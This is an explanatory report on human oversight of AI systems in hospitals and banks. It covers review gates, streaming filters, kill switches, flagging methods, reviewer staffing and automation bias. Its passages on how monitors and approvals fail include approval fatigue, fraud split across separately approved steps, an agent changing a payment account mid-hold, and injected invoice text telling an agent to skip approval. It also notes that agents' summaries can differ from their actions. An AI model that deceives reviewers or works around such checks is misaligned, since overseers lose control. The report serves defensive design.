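| Input | Who is asking, whether the topic is allowed, whether the right records exist | Decide beforehand which requests the model may answer; take over an urgent one | Software: under a second. Person: minutes |
| Generation | Each sentence, for banned or harmful content | Stop the system after an alarm | Software: a fraction of a second per sentence. Person: several seconds |
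| Hold before display | Doses, dates and names, against the record | Read the whole answer beside the record | Software: seconds. Person: one to five minutes |
| Approval gate before an action | Amounts and recipients, against limits and approved lists | Judge whether the action makes sense; phone someone | Software: seconds. Person: minutes to hours |
| Undo period | Whether the action matches what the reviewer approved | Cancel it, or warn the people affected | Until the action becomes final |
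| Audit | Every log, for patterns | Examine a sample of cases closely | Days to weeks |

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published a report on human oversight in 2025. According to Radical Compliance's *Keeping Humans in the AI Loop*, the report treats the period before an output takes effect as the critical time to intervene. How much a person can do in that time depends first on reading speed.

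### A person can't read as fast as a model writes

Language models produce text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word by OpenAI's estimate. A model that produces 100 tokens a second therefore writes about 4,500 words a minute. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed speeds of 50–67 tokens a second for GPT-6 Astra, 77–94 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 89–99 for Gemini 4 Carbon, depending on the settings. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) estimates from 190 studies that people read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute.

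At 100 tokens a second, a model finishes a 300-word answer in four seconds. By then, an average reader has read about 16 words and needs another 72 seconds to finish, or longer if they look anything up. Choosing a slower model wouldn't solve this, because even Command A, the slowest model with a listed speed, writes about three times as fast as people read. The fastest, Celeris-1, writes about 71,000 words a minute.

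The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggests requiring a person to intervene when a language model starts generating offensive, illegal or inappropriate output. Based on this calculation, a person can do that only if software alerts them or delays the text.

Some models also take a long time to start answering. At their highest settings, GPT-6 Astra took almost six minutes and Claude Opus 5.5 took more than ten, according to Artificial Analysis. When a question is urgent, this wait leaves a person less time to review the answer.

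Speech is a partial exception. Audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180 words a minute. If a voice agent speaks at 160 words a minute and its full text is ready when it starts, a reviewer reading at 238 will be 78 words ahead after a minute, or about 29 seconds of speech. That is enough time to cut the agent off before it speaks a wrong dose, if the reviewer recognises the error at once and is watching only one call. If the agent's replies are short, the reviewer never builds up that lead.

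### Hold the words, limit them, or review the action

A hospital or bank can hold the whole output until someone has checked it. It can also limit what the model may stream, so that opening hours appear at once but anything containing a dose waits for a check. For agents, the institution can review their actions instead of their text.

Cloud providers already offer versions of the hold. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Amazon's filters. By default, the filter scans each chunk of text before the user sees it, which adds a delay. In the other mode, the user sees the text immediately while the filter scans it in the background. The filter can then block only later chunks, so a patient would already have read a wrong dose in the opening chunk.

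OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* warns that partial text is harder to moderate. Moderation scores arrive only after the model has finished, so a developer who streams the text may learn of a problem after the user has read the answer. OpenAI advises developers to check the scores before they show the output or act on it. OpenAI may also delay streaming itself, which its *Safety checks* lists as a mild first response to possible abuse.

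Checking after every sentence is a compromise between speed and context. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds each sentence in a buffer while a second model checks it together with everything before it. The main model writes the next sentence in the meantime, so the user waits mainly for the first one. The checker caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. At that rate, a chatbot that gave 10,000 safe answers a day would interrupt about 740 of them. When the checker flags an unsafe answer only at the second sentence, the user may already have seen the first.

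*Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a checker that tries to act earlier by estimating from a partial answer how harmful the likely continuations are. The paper reports a score of 81.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, a small gain over the 80.4 of an existing checker of similar size. Forecasting is difficult with medical advice because a safe answer can sound alarming partway through. For example, a model might write "Some people double the next dose after missing one" before adding that nobody should do this.

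Developers tested both checkers on general harmful content, such as instructions for illegal activities. "Take six tablets every day" is harmless by that standard even if the prescription says once a week, so software needs access to the prescription to catch the error.

In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) built a system along these lines for plain-language medication instructions. Software compares the generated text with structured data on the drug's dose, timing and route (how the patient takes it). If the text contradicts the data or lacks a safety warning, the software sends it to a person, who must review it before release. They have not yet tested the system with users, so the share of errors it catches is unknown.

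An agent's action is often easier to check than its text. The agent may write thousands of words while it works out a payment, but the payment has a payee, an account, an amount and a date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how the agent must pause before a consequential action, present structured information to a person, and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision.

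The reviewer has to see the actual fields. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error. For example, "Pay the July invoice" may be right while one digit of the account number is wrong. If the agent asks only after taking an irreversible action, the paper calls that notification rather than control.

Software can enforce such a gate reliably. In a simulation of robots working around people, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) found that the gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, and that without the gate every such request went ahead. But the simulated approvals were random, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person would have approved the right requests.

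### What the reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the source record to judge a draft, so the screen should show them side by side. The record might be the prescription and recent blood tests, or the original invoice. The screen should also show what will happen if the reviewer approves. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studies how software practitioners oversee agents, recommends that tools make the consequences and reversibility of actions clearer. For example, "Approve payment?" would be better written as "Send £240,000 to an account this supplier has never used. We may not be able to get it back."

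The system should name what it is unsure of as well. The Financial Stability Board's draft mentions confidence scores, but "82% confident" doesn't tell a pharmacist where to look, whereas "no kidney test since March" does. (Producing a reliable score is a separate statistical problem.)

The reviewer must have enough time for the slowest necessary check, which may be a phone call. In a checklist published in May, EDPS (2026) asks for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high. Commenting on the checklist, the law firm DLA Piper says that many projects become fragile when their documents provide for a person in the loop but the actual workflow gives that person little time or information.

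Competence depends on the task. A pharmacist can judge whether a dose is safe, but a patient can better judge whether the instructions make sense. Jerry and colleagues assign those roles separately.

Reviewers also need the authority to refuse without fear of repercussions, as the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) notes in its summary of the EDPS report. Even with that authority, a reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of payments released has a good reason not to refuse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends removing such targets and keeping the reviewer's role separate from anyone who benefits from approval.

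A reviewer often needs to do more than approve or reject an action. Amazon's agent service can ask a person for simple confirmation, or it can return control to the person, who can then change the details or add context. Returning control helps when a payment is correct except for the date.

For the most dangerous decisions, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. A pharmacist would read the prescription and enter "six tablets, once a week" before seeing the AI's draft. This might take an extra 20 seconds and would make the pharmacist less likely to anchor on the draft. Doing the same for appointment letters would waste time, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

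Adding more approval prompts can make oversight worse, because users get used to them and stop examining what they approve. Anthropic and Perplexity both identify this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. This is another reason to reserve the prompts for dangerous steps.

### When nobody answers, or someone presses stop

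According to Fox Rothschild's summary, the EDPS report lists as a myth the idea that operators are always ready and able to take over. Every hold therefore needs a time limit and a safe fallback for when it expires.

For most payments, the fallback is not to send the money. For an emergency call that a model has ranked as minor, the fallback is to treat the call as urgent. In both cases, the organisation chooses the mistake that is easier to put right. But if every unanswered call became urgent, the ambulances would run out, so a supervisor should get an alert before the time expires. Releasing the output automatically is rarely a good fallback for a high-risk use, because the gate then only adds a delay.

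A kill switch raises a similar problem, because stopping a system can do harm. Automated insulin pumps, which aren't generative, adjust the dose according to glucose readings. If switching off the automation also cut off the insulin, a patient with type 1 diabetes could become dangerously ill within hours. When the automation is switched off, such pumps typically return to a preset background dose, and the patient or a nurse takes over the adjustments.

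An open trading position needs the same care. Suppose an agent buys £10 million of shares and is about to sell index futures of the same value to protect the bank if the market falls. If someone presses the kill switch between the two trades, the bank holds the shares without that protection. A 2% fall would cost it about £200,000, even though the switch worked as designed. The bank needs a trader who can see the position immediately and sell either the futures, as planned, or the shares.

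Shen (2025), in *GenAI on Wall Street*, draws on industry experience to describe a trading desk's kill-switch procedure, which specifies who may authorise the stop, who investigates and fixes the fault, who verifies the fix, and who allows trading to resume. Some desks have a single button, while others have staff log in to a server and type commands. Typing commands takes longer, and that delay would have been expensive when Knight Capital was losing an average of about $10 million a minute.

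Designers can also reduce the number of moments when stopping is dangerous. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents work with drafts, dry runs and staged execution wherever the task permits. The order of steps also matters, so an agent moving an appointment should book the new one before it cancels the old one.

### A question about a drug dose

In an invented example, a patient with rheumatoid arthritis takes methotrexate, six 2.5 mg tablets once a week. At 7 pm on a Sunday, when the dose is due, the patient asks the hospital's chatbot how many tablets to take and how often, and mentions having started an antibiotic from another clinic. The model's 120-word draft reply gives the dose as six tablets every day, and people have died from taking a weekly methotrexate dose daily.

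**Input.** Software confirms the patient's identity, recognises a question about a dose and finds the prescription within about a second. If the patient instead reports having taken too many tablets, the software should show emergency instructions and call a person immediately.

**Generation.** The model takes about two seconds to write the reply. None of it streams to the patient, who sees only a message that the hospital is checking the prescription. A filter for harmful content finds nothing wrong.

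**Hold.** Software extracts "every day" from the draft, finds "once a week" in the record and blocks the reply. The case then goes to a pharmacist, because automatically correcting the frequency would not address the possible danger from the antibiotic. Trimethoprim, a common treatment for bladder infections, can make methotrexate dangerously toxic, and a prescription from another clinic may not be in the hospital's record.

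**Review.** The draft waits in the queue for 15 minutes. The pharmacist then spends 30 seconds reading it, 90 seconds on the prescription and blood tests, three minutes asking the patient which antibiotic it is, and one minute writing a correct answer. The patient has a reply at 7:21. A weekly dose can usually wait until the next day, so the chatbot can safely ask the patient not to take it until the pharmacist replies.

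That holding message would be wrong for someone asking about insulin before a meal or about a missed epilepsy tablet. The hospital needs a different message and time limit for each group of drugs like these.

**Fallback.** If no pharmacist has answered by 8 pm, the draft stays blocked. The chatbot instead shows instructions that pharmacists wrote in advance, telling the patient to take methotrexate once a week and to speak to someone before taking the antibiotic. It also gives the number of a staffed phone line.

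**Undo.** Suppose the checks had failed, the patient had read "every day" at 7 pm, and the antibiotic was harmless. Sunday's six tablets would still be the correct weekly dose. The overdose would begin on Monday evening, so a pharmacist who reviewed the weekend's answers on Monday morning could phone the patient in time. If the chatbot had instead got the strength wrong and told the patient to take six 10 mg tablets, the overdose would have begun on Sunday night. Errors in the same answer can leave very different amounts of time to correct them, and the hospital has to plan for the shortest.

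### A £240,000 transfer

A company uses its bank's AI agent to pay suppliers. At 2 pm an invoice for £240,000 arrives by email from a supplier the company has paid before, but with new bank details. The bank's cut-off for payment that day is 5 pm. (The case and its timings are again invented.)

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | Software matches the invoice to an order and scans the email for text aimed at the agent, such as an instruction to skip approval |
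| 2:01 | The agent drafts the payment, which it has no power to send |
| 2:02 | Software finds that the account differs from the one on file, and sends the draft to a reviewer |
| 2:32 | The reviewer opens the case and compares the payment with the original invoice |
| 2:37 | The reviewer phones the supplier, using the number on file and not the one on the invoice |
| 2:52 | The supplier answers the question about the account |

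If the supplier says it hasn't changed banks, the reviewer refuses the payment, blocks the new account and reports an attempted fraud. If the supplier confirms the change, a second reviewer checks the payment by 3:05. The bank then holds it for 30 minutes, during which either reviewer or the company can cancel it. If no one does, the bank releases it at 3:35, with 85 minutes to spare.

The software flagged the new account but couldn't confirm that the supplier had changed banks. That required a phone call, which took longer than all the reading. A bank that allowed only two minutes per review because the payment has just four fields would have left no time for the call, which was the most useful check.

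The approval should cover only this payee, account, amount and date. If any of these changes before release, the approval should lapse and the reviewers should start again. Otherwise the agent could alter the account during the 30-minute hold, perhaps after reading a second email, and send the money with two valid approvals attached.

If the bank can't reach the supplier by 5 pm, it holds the payment. At 8% annual interest, one day's delay on £240,000 costs about £53. Some delays do much more harm, such as causing someone to miss a deadline for buying a house, so the bank should pass those cases to a senior member of staff well before the cut-off.

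### Harm that builds up over many steps

The events could also happen in a different order. On Monday the agent submits a request to update the supplier's bank details, and a reviewer approves it as routine administration. On Wednesday the agent submits a request to pay £240,000 to an existing supplier at the account on file, and another reviewer approves it because everything matches. Each approval looks reasonable, but together they complete the fraud. The bank needs a rule that connects the steps, for example by treating any account that changed within the past 30 days as new.

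In medicine, the steps may be small changes in the same direction. Suppose a model repeatedly recommends raising a patient's daily insulin dose by 10%, and a different nurse approves each increase. After eight increases, a dose of 20 units has become about 43, although no nurse saw a rise of more than about four units. If the screen also showed the total change since the last full review, and the system required a doctor's approval for any total rise above 25%, a doctor would have to approve the third increase.

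Mitchell and colleagues suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and a person examines all the changes together. This would make the link between the new account and the payment easier to see. Batch review prevents harm only if the changes are still drafts when the reviewer sees them.

Reviewers also need to be able to rule out a whole approach, and *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that tools distinguish this from denying a single action. For example, someone who rejects a payment to a suspicious account will usually want to block the account too, since the agent could otherwise submit the payment to a different reviewer the next day. But software shouldn't turn repeated approvals into standing permission, because twenty in a row may reflect fatigue.

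Finding these patterns requires good logs. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests recording the agent's reasoning at each decision, the final outcome, and the agent's criteria for success. A hospital or bank should also keep the model version, the source record as it stood at the time, exactly what the reviewer saw, and the reviewer's decision and reasons. Software outside the agent's control should write the log, because an agent's account of its work can differ from what it did. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking agents' summaries against the raw record of their actions.

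Logs can reveal weak reviewing too. In its framework for agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends regular audits of human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues say one warning sign is that reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. If a reviewer approves the £240,000 case eight seconds after opening it, they can't have called the supplier in that time. But Mitchell and colleagues caution that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure. A reviewer who knows the bank is timing each case can leave it open for five minutes without reading it, so an auditor should also look for the record of the phone call.

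## How can a system tell which outputs need a person, and how many reviewers does that take?

A hospital or bank that can't have someone read every output needs software to choose which ones to hold for review. Software can do this in several ways, each of which misses different errors. The chatbot reply that told a patient to take methotrexate "every day" instead of "once a week" is hard for all of them to catch because it reads as well as the correct instruction.

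### Fixed rules

The simplest method is to hold for review every output on a listed topic, such as drug doses, or above a set value, such as payments over £5,000. A rule works quickly, and an auditor can see why it stopped a case. It also doesn't depend on how sure the model is, so a rule that held all answers about doses would stop the methotrexate reply even if the model repeated the same mistake every time.

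But a rule misses whatever its writers didn't think of. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied rule-based software, which isn't generative, at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. From January to March 2024, the software flagged two to four doses of mometasone nasal spray a month. In April pharmacists revised the dosage rule for young children, and in May the software flagged 3,022. Over the year, 85% of the mometasone prescriptions it flagged for dosage were never issued. The old rule had probably been letting thousands of similar prescriptions through.

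Rules can also flag far too much. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested ways of sorting money-laundering alerts and found that fixed rules caught 78% of the truly suspicious ones, but only 18% of the alerts they flagged were suspicious. A language model working alone caught 60%, and 31% of the alerts it flagged were suspicious. For every 100 suspicious alerts, the rules would therefore send investigators about 355 innocent ones and the language model about 134, but the language model would miss 18 more of the suspicious ones. Conventional machine learning did better overall than the language model alone.

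### The model's stated confidence

A developer can also prompt the model to state its confidence as a percentage, and hold for review any answer whose confidence is below a threshold. The percentage is well calibrated if answers given at 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Models tend to be overconfident, as *When Confidence Fails* (2026) notes in a study of missing clinical information.

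For flagging, it matters even more that wrong answers get lower stated confidence than right ones. Small models often fail at this. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. When nearly all answers have the same score, no threshold can separate the right ones from the wrong ones. The probabilities the models assigned to their own words predicted correctness much better than their stated confidence did.

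*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of the overconfidence in the models it studied to a small set of internal components. Adjusting only ten of them made the models' stated confidence considerably more accurate. A hospital that rents a model over the internet usually can't make such a change itself, so it would depend on the provider.

Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models on 1,810 medical exam questions and found that stated confidence was generally more reliable in the larger ones. Stated confidence was still a weaker signal than disagreement between repeated answers.

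### Disagreement between repeated answers

If a model is guessing, it will often guess differently the next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a score:

1. The software asks the model the same question several times, usually ten.
2. A language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "once a week" and "every seven days" count as one meaning.
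3. The software calculates how widely the answers spread across the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability that an answer has meaning c, and the sum runs over all the meanings. The original version uses the model's own word probabilities. When a provider doesn't reveal these, the share of sampled answers in each group works about as well. For ten answers about how often to take methotrexate, the second version gives:

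| Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 "once a week" | 0 |
| 9 "once a week", 1 "every day" | 0.33 |
| 5 "once a week", 5 "every day" | 0.69 |
| 10 "every day" | 0 |

The last row is the most dangerous case, but it gets the same score as the first. Semantic entropy measures consistency, so it can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, for example because its training data contained a common misconception. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and intend the method only for arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations.

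Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy scored a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time on average. The alternatives did so 69–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models tested are now several generations old.

On medical questions, Testoni and Calixto found that semantic entropy gave the strongest overall results, but its reliability varied by specialty and type of question. The smallest model they tested was the best at separating right answers from wrong ones but among the worst calibrated. A hospital therefore can't choose one threshold from an overall score and assume it will suit both cardiology and paediatrics.

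Their questions were multiple choice, so the answers were easy to group. Discharge summaries are much harder. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) explains that longer answers tend to differ in some detail, so each can end up in its own group. Ten answers in ten groups always score 2.30, however similar they are. To deal with this, Farquhar and colleagues split a text into single claims and tested each one separately. *Reverse Probing* (2026) adapted the method to clinical summaries by testing each sentence, but a simpler measure based on word probabilities within short stretches of text scored higher in most comparisons.

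Ten answers also need about ten times as much computing as one, although the model can produce them in parallel.

### Checks against the source

Software can instead compare the output with a document that should support it, such as a prescription or a company's accounts. This comparison can catch an error that the model repeats with complete confidence, because the evidence comes from outside the model.

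One crude check measures the share of an answer's three-word sequences that also appear in the source. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) tested this in *Beyond Binary Detection* on 15,443 pairs of right and wrong answers about US company filings. The median share was 55% for right answers and 34% for wrong ones. But a quarter of the right answers scored below 15%, often because they paraphrased the source, so a simple cut-off would hold many right answers for review.

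Small edits are also hard to detect. When the researchers had a model make targeted changes to correct answers, overlap averaged 27% for wrong answers and 32% for right ones. Changing "once a week" to "every day", for example, leaves most of a reply's wording intact. Comparing the frequency in the reply with the frequency field in the record would catch that change, but this check works only for facts that the hospital stores in a structured form.

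Developers can combine source checks with measures of uncertainty. *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* (2025) reports that this cut hallucinations by 92%. However, the test used only 200 constructed examples and GPT-3.5, an old model, and the wrong answers contained planted errors such as swapped company names. Real errors may be less clear-cut. Source checks also can't help when the source is wrong or incomplete.

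### A second model as judge

A second language model can read the question, the source and the answer, and check whether the source supports the answer. Unlike a word count, it can recognise a paraphrase.

Chen and colleagues tested such a judge on 4,085 answers about company filings and found it 80.2% accurate. About 89% of the answers were wrong, so flagging every answer would have been more accurate, at about 89%. But their figures imply that the judge caught about 78% of the wrong answers while flagging only about 3% of the right ones.

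It missed 5% of invented or misstated regulations and 7% of wrong numbers, but 38% of reasoning errors. Surprisingly, it was worse at catching answers that departed further from the truth. Unlike an altered profit figure, an unsound argument may not contradict any particular line in the filing.

An improved version reached 95.6%, but its prompt included the correct answer. A bank that already had that answer wouldn't need a judge, so the lower figure is the better guide to real use.

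A judge can also share the first model's mistakes, especially if both were trained on similar data. If both wrongly classify a drug as safe in pregnancy, the judge will approve the error. Using a model from another company may help, but giving the judge a current drug reference is probably safer.

### Learning when to defer

The methods so far produce a score, and someone still has to choose the threshold. A system that learns to defer uses past cases to decide when to pass a question to a person. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the best rule for a system whose reviewers have limited time. It should defer if

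chance that the answer is right < 1 − (cost of deferring ÷ cost of a wrong answer)

This resembles the earlier test of whether review is worth its cost, but it applies to a single output. If deferring to a person costs £6 and a wrong answer costs £60, the system should defer whenever its chance of being right is below 90%. If a wrong answer costs £6,000, the threshold rises to 99.9%.

The cost of deferring includes the delay to everyone else in the queue, so it rises when reviewers are busy. If it rose from £6 to £60, the threshold for the £6,000 error would fall from 99.9% to 99%, and the system would release more answers unchecked. This may minimise total cost, but patients who ask at a busy time get less protection. When the queue is full, the system has to release the answer, so a hospital should add a safe fallback.

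Another problem is that such a system learns whether an answer was right only if a person reviews it. If its first few cases make a certain kind of answer look reliable, it may stop deferring those answers and never get the reviews that would show it was wrong. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm therefore assumes low accuracy until it has enough reviews. In tests on medical exam questions with a small Qwen model, taking the queue into account kept costs lower when experts couldn't keep up with deferred cases.

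Those experts always gave the right answer, which real reviewers don't. The system also judged confidence by how much repeated answers agreed, so it could learn that unanimous answers are right 97% of the time, but not which ones are wrong.

### How many reviewers 10,000 outputs need

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs a day and 1% of them, or 100, are seriously wrong. A detector flags 80% of the wrong outputs (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the rest (its specificity). It catches 80 real errors and misses 20. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900 outputs, which adds 495 false alarms. Reviewers get 575 cases, of which only 14% are real errors.

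Assume that reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see, take four minutes per case and review for six hours a day. The table compares this with a lower flagging threshold, which catches more errors but raises more false alarms, and with reviewing everything. (All the numbers are illustrative.)

| | Standard threshold | Lower threshold | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 95% | – |
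| Specificity | 95% | 80% | – |
| Cases to review | 575 | 2,075 | 10,000 |
| Share that are real errors | 14% | 4.6% | 1% |
| Errors stopped | 56 | about 67 | 70 |
| Reviewers needed | 6.4 | 23 | 111 |

Reviewing everything stops 14 more errors than the standard threshold but takes about 105 more reviewers. Even then, 30 errors get through. The 70% figure is also generous to full review if people pay less attention when nearly every case is fine. (Why reviewers miss errors is a separate question.)

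A better model doesn't reduce reviewers' work much. If only 0.1% of outputs were wrong, the same detector would flag eight real errors and about 500 good outputs. The bank would still need 5.6 reviewers, and more than 98% of their cases would be false alarms. To save reviewers' time, the bank would have to improve the detector's specificity.

The lower threshold adds 1,500 reviews a day and stops about ten more errors. At £6 per review, stopping each extra error costs about £860. That would be worth paying to prevent an error in a drug dose but not in an appointment letter, so a higher impact tier justifies a lower threshold.

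The hospital can lower the threshold for only some outputs. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs concern drug doses and have the same 1% error rate. Lowering the threshold only for those adds 150 reviews a day, which requires about 1.7 more reviewers instead of 17.

Moving a fixed limit can change the workload just as sharply. US banks must generally report cash deposits of more than $10,000. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, doubling that limit would have cut these reports by 65% in 2018.

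None of these thresholds reveals the errors the detector misses. With the standard threshold, 20 errors remain among 9,425 unflagged outputs. Checking 100 of those outputs at random each day would take 1.1 extra reviewers and catch one of the missed errors about once a week. That is slow, but it is one of the few ways to find errors that the model repeats with confidence.

### Why reviewers need spare time

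The figure of 6.4 reviewers assumes that they are never idle. In practice cases arrive unevenly, and a queue that builds up during a busy spell clears only if reviewers have spare time later. For a single reviewer, a standard formula gives the average time from a case's arrival to a decision:

service time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of working time that the reviewer spends on cases. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and vary widely in length. At 80% utilisation, a case that needs four minutes of review takes 20 minutes on average, including 16 minutes of waiting. At 95% it takes 80 minutes. At 100% the queue tends to keep growing.

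Some cases take much longer than the average. Under the same assumptions, about 22% take more than 30 minutes even at 80% utilisation, so if the bank can hold a payment for only that long, those decisions would come too late.

If reviewers share one queue, eight of them could handle the 575 cases at about 80% utilisation, and the average case would take just over five minutes instead of 20. This works only if any reviewer can take any case. If a hospital sends all cancer drugs to one pharmacist, the single-reviewer formula still applies to those drugs.

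When doctors at the Shanghai hospital gave a reason for keeping certain flagged prescriptions, the software sent those prescriptions to a pharmacist if one was online. If the pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds, the software allowed the prescription. Tang and colleagues report that 295 of the 1,384 prescriptions in this review, or 21%, timed out. With so little time, even a short queue can let prescriptions through without review.

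Queues can also grow for years. NYDFS (2025), New York's financial regulator, found serious failings in money-laundering controls at Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App. According to BankersOnline, Block's backlog of alerts grew from 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020, partly because the company did not predict how many alerts new customers would generate. The law firm Willkie (2025) notes that Block filed some reports of suspicious activity more than a year after the alert.

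### Alert fatigue

False alerts can wear down attention as repeated approval prompts do, even in a well-staffed team. The longest record of this alert fatigue comes from software, mostly not generative, that warns doctors and pharmacists about drug interactions. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) combined the available studies in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of these alerts.

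A high override rate doesn't prove fatigue, because many alerts should be overridden. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* examined 1,799 medication alerts and judged only 105, or 5.8%, to be both appropriate and relevant to the patient. A clinician who judged every alert correctly would have overridden the other 94%. The important figure is how often people dismiss correct alerts, but the evidence on this is poor. In the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and researchers had no consistent measure of fatigue.

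Some evidence suggests that the number of alerts can itself make reviewers less vigilant. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a UK study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who got fewer than ten. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports, and busy wards might produce both more alerts and more overrides.

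It is also unclear how much harm these alerts prevent. *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms* (Baysari, Li and colleagues) compared two Australian hospitals that introduced electronic records with interaction alerts and three that introduced records without alerts. The alerts made no significant difference to patient harm. However, only 0.5% of the 37,229 potential interactions had harmed anyone, so a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

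Money-laundering alerts have an even lower yield. Napier AI, which sells software for this work, cites a GAO report about a US community bank that reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018. Only 60 led to an investigation and nine to a report of suspicious activity, or one report for about every 780 alerts. An investigator could go months without seeing a case worth reporting and easily come to expect the next alert to be innocent too.

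The most direct remedy is to remove alerts that achieve little. In Shanghai, reminders that doctors could ignore made up 42% of all flags, but removing them all would have lost at most 517 of the 40,877 stopped prescriptions (1.3%). Flags that required a change stopped 97%, though mainly because the software wouldn't issue the prescription otherwise. A hospital has to reserve such blocks for rules that are almost always right, or doctors will be unable to prescribe drugs that some patients need.

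Software can also learn which alerts each doctor tends to override and stop showing them. This needs more caution, because an override may result from good judgement or from fatigue. If a tired doctor has been dismissing valid warnings about kidney damage, the software would learn to hide those warnings. A pharmacist should check a sample of the overrides against patients' records before the software suppresses any type of alert.

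## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

The staffing figures for 10,000 outputs a day are based on the assumption that reviewers recognise 70% of the errors that reach them. In several experiments, reviewers recognised a much smaller share. Most of these experiments tested doctors, often with non-generative software, and there is less evidence on bank staff.

### Wrong suggestions on medical images

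In an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Beside each image was a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, although the researchers had simulated it. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

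| Radiologist's experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half right after a wrong suggestion. The table probably overstates the harm, though, because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones instead of with no suggestion, and part of the gap comes from the help that right suggestions gave. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, a far higher error rate than that of products in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

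Reviewers can also miss an error because the software flagged nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without prompts from a non-generative system. For cancers the system missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many errors, but it suggests that when a hospital flags some outputs for review, staff may assume the rest are safe.

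Experience sometimes protects reviewers from being misled by an AI system's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with marks from an AI system. When the marks were false alarms, inexperienced readers' "unremarkable" ratings fell from 19 of 30 without the marks to 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers gave 19 of 30 both times, possibly because a mark on a blood vessel shows an expert where to look and can be checked in seconds. A single rating of the whole image gives the expert much less to check.

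People also defer to advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy about as much whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. A second reviewer who reads the first reviewer's verdict before looking at the case may therefore defer to it even when it is wrong.

### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in 2025. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the cases.

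Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That difference is averaged over all the cases, including three in which both groups got error-free advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the misleading cases was about 28 points. The doctors didn't have to open the recommendations, so making AI advice optional may protect patients less than it seems to. The trial doesn't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group for comparison.

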